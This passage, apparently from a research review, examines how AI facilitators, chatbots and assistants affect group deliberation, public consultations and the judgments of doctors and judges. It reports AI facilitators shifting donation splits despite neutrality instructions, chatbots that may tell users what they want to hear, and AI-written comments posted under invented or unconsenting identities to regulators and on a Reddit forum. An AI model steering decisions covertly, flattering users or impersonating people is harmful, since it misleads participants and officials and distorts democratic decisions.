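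Sharing more information does not fully explain the improvement. Groups shared an average of 1.7 of the privately held facts about the best candidate without the AI, 2.3 when it addressed the whole group, and 1.9 when it wrote to members privately. Only the rise to 2.3 was significant, yet both versions improved decisions equally. With the private version, groups spent less of their discussion repeating facts everybody had. Participants preferred the shared version, and some disliked that the private assistant told each member something different.

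### Why more facts did not always mean better choices

Alsobay and colleagues found more sharing without better decisions. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without one, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups, compared with 39%. The AI was persistent about this. In 68% of its messages it addressed a particular member, whereas human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. (The human facilitators were ordinary participants, and groups that had one did no better than groups left alone.)

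Yet only 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator. The difference was not significant, but with 70 groups in each condition, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the AI is unlikely to have improved the groups' choices by more than about six points. Córdova and colleagues found an increase of 24 points, with a margin of about 17. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments.

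The groups had often uncovered enough facts to choose well, and most of the failure came later, when they had to weigh those facts against their first impressions. Alsobay and colleagues gave each city one point for every favourable fact a group mentioned and subtracted one for every unfavourable fact. If groups had chosen the city with the highest score, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those without a facilitator would have picked the best one. The final choice was also more closely associated with facts about the city everyone had favoured at the start than with facts about the best city.

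Several differences between the experiments could explain why this happened in one and less in the other.

In the hiring task, one of the three members began with evidence for the best candidate. The AI only had to keep the group considering that person's view while the others shared what they knew. In the city task, all five members began with evidence for the same wrong city, so even a discussion that went well by ordinary standards could end with the group confidently agreeing on the wrong city. This seems the most important difference between the tasks, because it resembles the correlated error in the jury example. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving all members the same wrong favourite as a harder test.

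The hiring task also had a simple rule. Once the facts were known, anyone could count the exceptional ratings, and the researchers' instructions to the AI included a model summary that listed those ratings for each candidate. Groups have no such rule for weighing humid weather against friendly residents, and a hospital panel has none for weighing three extra months of life against severe nausea.

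The AI in the hiring task also had the advantage of knowing which attributes each member had information about, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person about research funding. The AI in the city task had no information about the options. A real facilitator might know that the pharmacist understands drug interactions, but it would seldom have a list of what each member knows.

Finally, GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o, it chose when to speak, and it could argue for a rival candidate. Córdova and colleagues think its combination of summaries, nudges and objections may explain their success. That is possible, but they tested the three together, and nearly every participant received a summary while fewer received an objection or a nudge. Running both facilitators on both tasks would show how much the outcome depends on the AI and how much on the task.

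### Steering a group without meaning to

A facilitator that adds no facts of its own can still influence the outcome. Parisi and colleagues had groups hold three five-minute discussions, each about how to split a donation between a different set of three charities. The donations were real and totalled $7,200, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where the money went. In the main experiment, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement.

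Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for an increase, because at least half of the discussions without an AI already ended in complete agreement on the researchers' measure. The summarising AI did, however, lower the average share that people gave to the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 percentage points, and the AI that stepped in lowered it by 5.5 points. The researchers had told both AIs to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas.

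Transcripts suggest how this could happen. When one member proposed an unusual split, the AI tended to repeat it in its summary. This made the proposal look more official and gave the group a number to start from. The summarising AI also wrote more words per round than the three people combined (186 against 128), so whatever it repeated was hard to miss. Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for these shifts. They compared many charities, so some differences would appear by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for those involving the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001). They call the effect "algorithmic steering", though nothing suggests that the AI was aiming at a particular result.

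A five-point shift is small in a single committee and may do no harm. But if a thousand committees used the same facilitator, their decisions would all shift in the same direction, whereas the quirks of a thousand human chairs might cancel out. Each committee would also believe it had reached its decision on its own.

Participants preferred the rounds with an AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they took turns no more equally than before and wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues also state that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where steering occurred. Their evidence is weak, because none of their published survey questions is about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with and without the AI, and the rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with it and 4.5 without. It is safer to conclude that participants liked having the facilitator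 and showed little sign of noticing its influence. A committee therefore can't tell from its members' satisfaction whether a facilitator is affecting its decisions.

### Help for the person who disagrees

In the jury example, a panel can catch most of the AI's mistakes if the one member who sees a mistake speaks up and the others listen. Differences in rank make both less likely. A junior doctor who doubts the AI's argument for a drug may keep quiet when three consultants have already accepted it.

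In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recreated this pressure with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. The groups discussed business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. Seniors read instructions that favoured a safe option, while the juniors' instructions favoured a bold one.

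Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o acted as a devil's advocate and questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to protect juniors better than the AI's counterarguments alone.

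| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus the junior's relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors, but not safer. Having the AI relay the juniors' objections made their experience worse on every measure in the table. Interviews suggest this was partly because juniors watched the seniors ignore their points and could not defend them without revealing themselves as the source. One senior said of the AI's messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, and some felt it had distorted what they meant.

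Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to use an AI to hide who is dissenting. A colleague's objection is evidence of what that colleague knows and believes. If the AI posts it instead, the seniors can't tell that a person with relevant experience is worried, and they may dismiss the objection as routine machine output. A devil's advocate that objects to everything has the same weakness, because its objections are no evidence that the majority is wrong.

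About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer and Lee and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these decisions were not necessarily bad. The hiring experiment offers more hope that AI objections can improve a decision, because the facilitator argued for neglected candidates and the groups more often chose the best one. But the group members were equals who shared a bonus for being right together, so nobody risked anything by changing their mind or asking someone else to.

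## What do AI arguments do to public deliberation?

When a health service decides whether to fund an expensive drug for a whole country, it may invite written comments from the public or bring citizens together to discuss the question. AI systems can now take part in both by informing citizens, suggesting arguments, drafting a group's conclusions or writing comments in people's names.

Public deliberation aims to do more than find out what people think. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* describes a process in which people question claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 such processes worldwide and credits them with producing legitimate outcomes and more capable citizens.

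Accuracy can't measure success at these aims, partly because many public decisions depend on values. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys, which meant deciding how much extra years of life should count against a long wait or an urgent need. After many rounds of public consultation, the new formula weighed ten factors. If an expert had written the same formula at the start, patients would have had no say in it.

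That process took 20 years, which is one reason for the interest in AI. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. A referendum achieves the first two but not the third, while a citizens' assembly achieves the last two but involves few people. AI might make careful discussion practical for large numbers of people.

Researchers have no score for accuracy, so they measure things like which way opinions move, how many arguments come up, how many people endorse the result, and who is willing to join. Any of these measures can improve while the deliberation gets worse.

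### Do chatbots move opinion as deliberation does?

Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and state their opinions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging chatbots. If conversations with a chatbot move opinion in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll, the paper treats this as initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is good.

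Researchers assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on 65 policy proposals with the change in four Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-six of the proposals concerned the design of chatbots, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, climate and voting.

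Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02), but absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some models much less than others.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' effects are "broadly epistemically desirable", meaning roughly that the models improve people's beliefs. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, although they add that chatbots may change minds by a different route from deliberation, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

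A correlation can miss a bias that affects every question. Suppose support for three proposals changes by +1, 0 and −1 points in a poll, and by +2, +1 and 0 points after AI conversations. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, yet the AI has added a point of support to every proposal.

The average opinion can also stay the same while disagreement grows or shrinks. If two people start at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, the average is 5 whether they both move to 5 or separate to 2 and 8. In this study, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test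 this. The evidence that the AI conversations themselves increased the spread is weak, because the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The results may match because experts prepared the polls' briefing materials and the models learned from a great deal of expert writing, so both passed on the same information. That would be reassuring about the information, but people trust a Deliberative Poll largely because its participants had to answer opponents and could question experts on both sides. An AI-generated result would lack that basis for trust, even if deliberation would have led to the same result.

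A mismatch wouldn't prove harm either, since a chatbot may have information that emerged after the poll. The researchers left out immigration partly because the relevant facts had changed. The benchmark seems most useful for flagging shifts that should be investigated, such as if a company's chatbot moved people towards looser rules for chatbots when deliberating citizens had moved the other way. The result for these six models is mildly reassuring about chatbots in their ordinary settings, but it provides little evidence about models instructed to persuade, which can shift opinion much further.

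### A bot that adds missing arguments

An AI can also join a discussion among citizens instead of replacing it. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot that joined ten-minute text chats in which four or five people discussed whether hospitals and doctors should use AI. The researchers compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model identified which arguments on the list were missing from the chat, and the bot posted one of them as a "Have you considered…?" question, followed by a short explanation that the researchers had written in advance.

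Two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, varied how the bot appeared in the chat. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments per group.

| Bot appeared as | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | – | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | – | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot raised one or two more arguments. The bot suggested three, and responding to a suggestion counted as engaging with that argument, so groups may have taken up about half of its suggestions and otherwise talked as before. Labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, however, the number of arguments per person increased significantly only when the bot appeared as a moderator, with or without the AI label.

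The bot did not make people contribute more equally. In the second experiment, people in groups with any version of the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part. In three of the four versions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, although more arguments had come up. Vuk and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Perhaps each suggestion reminded people of those who weren't there, or perhaps the bot's messages interrupted a short chat.

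The experiments are good evidence that a bot can widen a discussion without hiding that it is an AI, but they did not measure whether people understood the extra arguments or weighed them well. The design was also unusually safe, because people had collected and written every argument and the model only chose which ones were missing from the discussion. A bot that wrote its own arguments could add false ones.

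Widening a discussion may still be safer than steering it towards agreement. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of Dutch students discuss climate policy with two kinds of AI. One raised objections from the viewpoint of people missing from the group, and the other summarised common ground. When the AI summarised common ground, students were more likely to move further in the direction their group already leaned. The study had only 16 students, so this is weak evidence, but it points to a risk in the best-known AI system for deliberation.

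### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers built that system to find statements a divided group could endorse, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
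2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predictions as if counting votes in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members rank those.

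To compare the system with people, the researchers made one person in each of 75 groups the mediator, gave them some training, and offered them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison used only first drafts, without the round of criticism.

In other groups, members agreed more after the full process. Agreement was measured as the gap between the shares on each side of an issue, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But those members didn't talk to one another either, so the experiment can't show whether the AI does better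 than an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In groups whose members disagreed, people with minority views made up 29% of members, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and about 36% in the revised ones. After the process, though, opinions were still more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

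Most objections concern the machine's purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement, keeps participants apart and reduces them to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation, not just help people agree.

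Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This answers the charge of forced consensus fairly well, since members can criticise a statement that misrepresents them, but not the complaint that they never have to respond to one another. Someone who endorses a well-written compromise may not be able to explain why the other side disagreed. The system also did not check facts, so a misinformed group could get a fluent statement that repeats its members' shared mistake.

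In a later paper, the system's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, warn that a system seeking the approval of 1,000 people might write something short and bland, and that people would struggle to tell whether it had invented some of the opinions it summarised. They propose dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results, so that people could compare each combined statement with the ones it came from. They also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct mistakes, because the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Both ideas still need testing.

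### Who would take part?

People in these experiments had already agreed to take part, usually for pay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked a representative sample of 1,850 German adults whether they would want to take part in an online deliberation. Each person read about six tasks involved, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three of the tasks as done by AI and three as done by humans.

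When humans did the task, people were interested in taking part in 47.4% of cases, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good deliberation was 56.9% with humans and 47.5% with AI. Among the 761 people who had rejected at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Interest fell by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but the loss was much larger among people who saw AI as risky. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived risks added about 0.13 points to the loss. Other things being equal, someone whose perceived risk was two points above average would lose about 0.56 points of interest, and someone two points below average would lose almost none. An AI-run assembly on whether hospitals should use AI would therefore tend to lose critics of AI, the people it most needed to hear from.

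People who have taken part are more positive. After discussions with the Habermas Machine, participants said in two-thirds of rounds that the group's final statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion did. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in each online political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested messages. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views, though their own policy positions did not change. The groups in Vuk's second experiment, however, were less happy with their bot.

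These findings are compatible with the German survey, because the survey measured what people expect, while the experiments measured the experience of people who had already agreed to take part. Sceptics might like an AI-run discussion if they tried one, but they may not attend. Stated interest is also only a rough guide to behaviour, so a better test would randomly invite people to a real assembly run by either AI or humans and record who came.

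### When officials count comments

Written consultations give officials arguments about an issue and indicate how many people care about it and who those people are. AI-written comments can supply good arguments while making the consultation worthless as a measure of who cares and how many.

Suppose a health service asks whether to fund a drug, and 300 people reply. The manufacturer then uses an AI to send 5,000 letters in the names of patients, each stating correctly that the drug extends life by three months on average. This claim is true, but officials may conclude that thousands of patients know about the side effects and want the drug anyway. If every letter is worded differently, one company's decision will also look like 5,000 separate judgments.

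Even when people use AI honestly, their letters are much weaker evidence that they care, because a letter can take a minute to write instead of an evening.

The best-documented AI case comes from Southern California, where the air quality agency's board voted in June 2025 on a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the messages, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Canary Media reports that the board rejected the plan seven to five.

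Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board. They may have, since one changed vote would have produced a tie, but board members could have had other reasons. No one knows how many of the 20,000 people had agreed to send a message. A real opponent of the plan who lets an AI write the letter is doing much the same thing as someone who signs a campaign's postcard.

The numbers are clearer for a British consultation on vaping in October 2023, although AI arguments played little part in it. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), quoting a newspaper report on a University of Edinburgh study, states that the health department classed 76% of 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans on disposable vapes. If all the bots opposed the plans, as almost all did, counting every response would have cut support to about 0.24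 × 79.6%, or 19%. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that officials noticed the bots and excluded them. Headlines about AI exaggerate what the bots did, because the bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, which doesn't require a language model.

False authorship also predates chatbots. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that public relations firms working for US telecoms companies sent regulators comments in the names of invented and dead people. Campaigns can now use chatbots to give each false author a different, plausible argument at almost no cost, which makes the fraud harder to spot.

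False authorship can also mislead ordinary participants. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling users. Some comments were falsely presented as coming from a survivor of sexual assault, or from a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Readers who changed their minds because of these stories relied on invented experiences. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

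### What the countermeasures cost

Officials could ignore the number of comments and consider only the reasons they give. US law allows this because it doesn't require agencies to consider volume at all (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). This would remove most of the reward for flooding a consultation, but people who want to register their opposition and have no new argument would lose their influence. Large numbers of comments also attract press coverage, which puts pressure on officials whatever the law requires.

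Those numbers can be wrong even without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the US government's comment website used to ask how many people a submission represented, and added any answer up to 999,999 to the public total. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on one proposal when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026, so people submitting a genuine petition can no longer use the form to report how many people signed it.

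Filtering out bots also excludes some real people. The British consultation had about 28,500 responses left after the exclusions. In a consultation of that size, a filter that wrongly rejected 2% of genuine responses would shut out nearly 600 people, probably without their knowing.

Rejecting everything that seems AI-written would be worse, because many honest people now write with AI, and a ban would fall hardest on those who struggle to write formal English. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator mainly to ordinary people using AI. Kommersant (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a Labour Party caseworker in Britain estimated that AI had helped to write half of the emails the party received. But if institutions accept all these messages, staff must read and answer them, and people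 with urgent problems may wait longer. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation, and this extra work makes that capacity harder to build.

Requiring proof of identity would stop most invented authors, but it would also deter people without the right documents and employees who fear being identified. Campaigns could still recruit real people to sign letters they had barely read.

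Contacting a random sample of senders, much as the Californian agency did, is less intrusive because it leaves nearly all genuine participants alone. If 5% of the comments are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false comment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), however many thousands of comments there are. Not everyone will reply, and a missing reply doesn't show whether a comment is false.

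Even if every comment is genuine, the people who choose to write are not a cross-section of the public. To learn what the public thinks, the health service would do better to survey a random sample, and then use the consultation to collect reasons and experiences that the survey might miss.

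## How do doctors and judges handle AI arguments?

Most participants in experiments on AI arguments are volunteers who know little about the subject and risk at most a small bonus if they are wrong. Members of a hospital panel know medicine, put their names to the decision and may have to face the patient's family. Expertise, responsibility and real stakes could each make them less likely to accept a bad AI argument. Researchers have tested the effect of expertise in several randomised trials with doctors. Responsibility and real stakes are harder to test, because it would be unethical to plant a false argument in a real patient's treatment or a real lawsuit.

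### Doctors who read planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

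Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That gap is an average over six cases, and the second group received flawed advice in only three of them. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians consulted the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

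The trial shows that AI training does not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had it. There was also no group without AI, so the physicians who got flawed advice might have scored just as badly on their own. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice and found that warnings about its accuracy raised AI-trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points, so the training had left at least some room for improvement.

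### When the AI cites its sources

Citations should make errors easier to catch, because a doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline it cites. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer of an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

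The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

| | Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the AI | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
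| No citation seemed to support the AI | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| All cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 65% (31 of 48) |

Chanda and colleagues warn that a citation that seems to support a wrong answer can lead a doctor to abandon a right one, as happened in 15 of 23 cases. The 92% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because physicians who saw no supporting citation rejected most advice, including two-thirds of the right advice. The AI was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in that row.

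Physicians were generally right to pay attention to citations. On questions where most of them saw support for the AI's answer, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the others. But a wrong answer can come with a genuine, relevant passage that doesn't quite establish it. The comparison is also limited because the wrong-advice figures rest on about two dozen cases each, and nobody assigned physicians to see support or not. A doctor who was already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read the citations more generously.

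These physicians gave up correct answers less often than the lay reviewers who heard a single adviser in Rahman's COVID-19 experiment (35% against 51%), but they also took correct advice less often (64% against 75%). Discrimination (d′), which measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, works out to about 0.7 for the physicians and 0.6 for the lay reviewers. The tasks were very different, so the exact figures mean little, but expertise seems to have made the physicians more cautious about AI advice and not much better at telling when it was correct.

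### Showing radiologists the reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied how the format of an AI's explanation affects specialists. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience, to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The ranges in the table reflect whether the AI's explanation, not its diagnosis, was correct.

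| What GPT-4 provided | AI's first diagnosis right | Gain over no AI (points) | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

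Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The reasoning may have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, and the AI that supplied it was also correct more often.

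The researchers tried to separate these effects in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for the AI's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases in which all three versions of the AI were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Accuracy on those cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the ranked list.

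The ranked list produced the most over-reliance, which is surprising because it showed the radiologists alternatives. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, students did well on LSAT questions when an AI commented on every option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The LSAT students had no other answers to consider. However, the AI made different mistakes in each of the three formats, and the 30% for step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases, so the list's mistakes may just have been harder to spot.

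### Does experience help?

The clearest evidence that AI suggestions can mislead doctors comes from an experiment in which doctors saw only ratings, with no arguments for them. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have led the radiologists to trust the rest.

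*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect of training in breast imaging, where more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias that less advanced trainees had. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study included only 20 residents.

Experience mattered less when doctors read longer AI analyses. In Spitzer's trial, the pattern of results was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that years of experience made no significant difference to the scores of 70 US physicians who used an AI to diagnose written cases. Perhaps a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can see at once that a rating is wrong, while a page of plausible reasoning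 gives an experienced doctor more to agree with. No trial has tested this by giving the same doctors the same wrong advice with and without an argument.

### Doctors with AI against the AI alone

The first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that giving physicians access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did far better by itself. Everett's team, which included several of the same researchers, suspected that doctors were using the chatbot badly. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on both. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

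| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | No significant improvement | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The last figure is calculated from Chanda's published counts. In Everett's trial, the difference between AI alone and doctors with AI was not significant. In Spitzer's trial, too, the AI alone beat every group of radiologists.

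In Chanda's study, under-reliance on the AI reduced the doctors' accuracy more than over-reliance did. The doctors were right in 608 of 736 cases, but would have been right in 644 if they had adopted every AI answer. They kept 31 correct answers of their own when the AI was wrong, but rejected 61 correct AI answers when their own were wrong. They also ended up wrong in six cases where they and the AI had both been right at first.

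These results undermine the assumption that a doctor's review always makes an AI's recommendation safer. Review helps only if the doctor fixes more errors than they introduce by rejecting correct recommendations. But the results don't mean that a hospital should let the AI decide. Someone had already examined these patients and written down the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to find. And in the trials with planted errors, following the AI every time would have produced the wrong answer in half of the cases.

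In Everett's trial, the AI's second opinions also seem to have been influenced by what the doctor had written, so the AI's agreement was weak evidence that the doctor was right. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of 29 matched cases.

Doctors who assessed the cases before consulting the AI then improved their final diagnosis or proposed next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. In the two groups, 96% and 97% of participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

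All of these trials used written cases, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics, where specialists received an AI's assessment before seeing some of their patients. The researchers then trained software to distinguish those doctors' notes from notes written without AI, but it did little better than chance. Extensive copying would probably have left traces, so the doctors apparently did not just adopt the AI's text. But the result can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment. Their decisions might also have looked the same because they paid the AI little attention.

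### Judges with an AI assistant

No study of judges is comparable to the medical trials with planted errors. The best evidence from working courts is a field experiment in Pakistan that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in footnotes that judges can open. Of 1,559 trial judges, 1,197 got the chatbot and a course on using it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

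Judges who took the course on the tool used it about four times as much as judges who took the general course. Districts with more judges trained on the tool also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

To measure quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment. By its ratings, the opinions of judges with the chatbot improved slightly relative to those of the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared opinions without knowing which was which agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). This is some evidence that the model's ratings did not simply reflect a bias toward text polished by another GPT model.

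These are good results for productivity, but we can learn little from them about how judges weigh AI arguments. A judge could accept a mistaken legal analysis, write it up clearly and never face an appeal. The chat logs give some reason for concern. According to a news report reproduced in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), about a fifth of the prompts asked the AI for the best decision, for legal reasoning, or for an opinion with little input from the judge. Training reduced that share and moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are hardest to verify, towards tasks such as improving a text they had already written.

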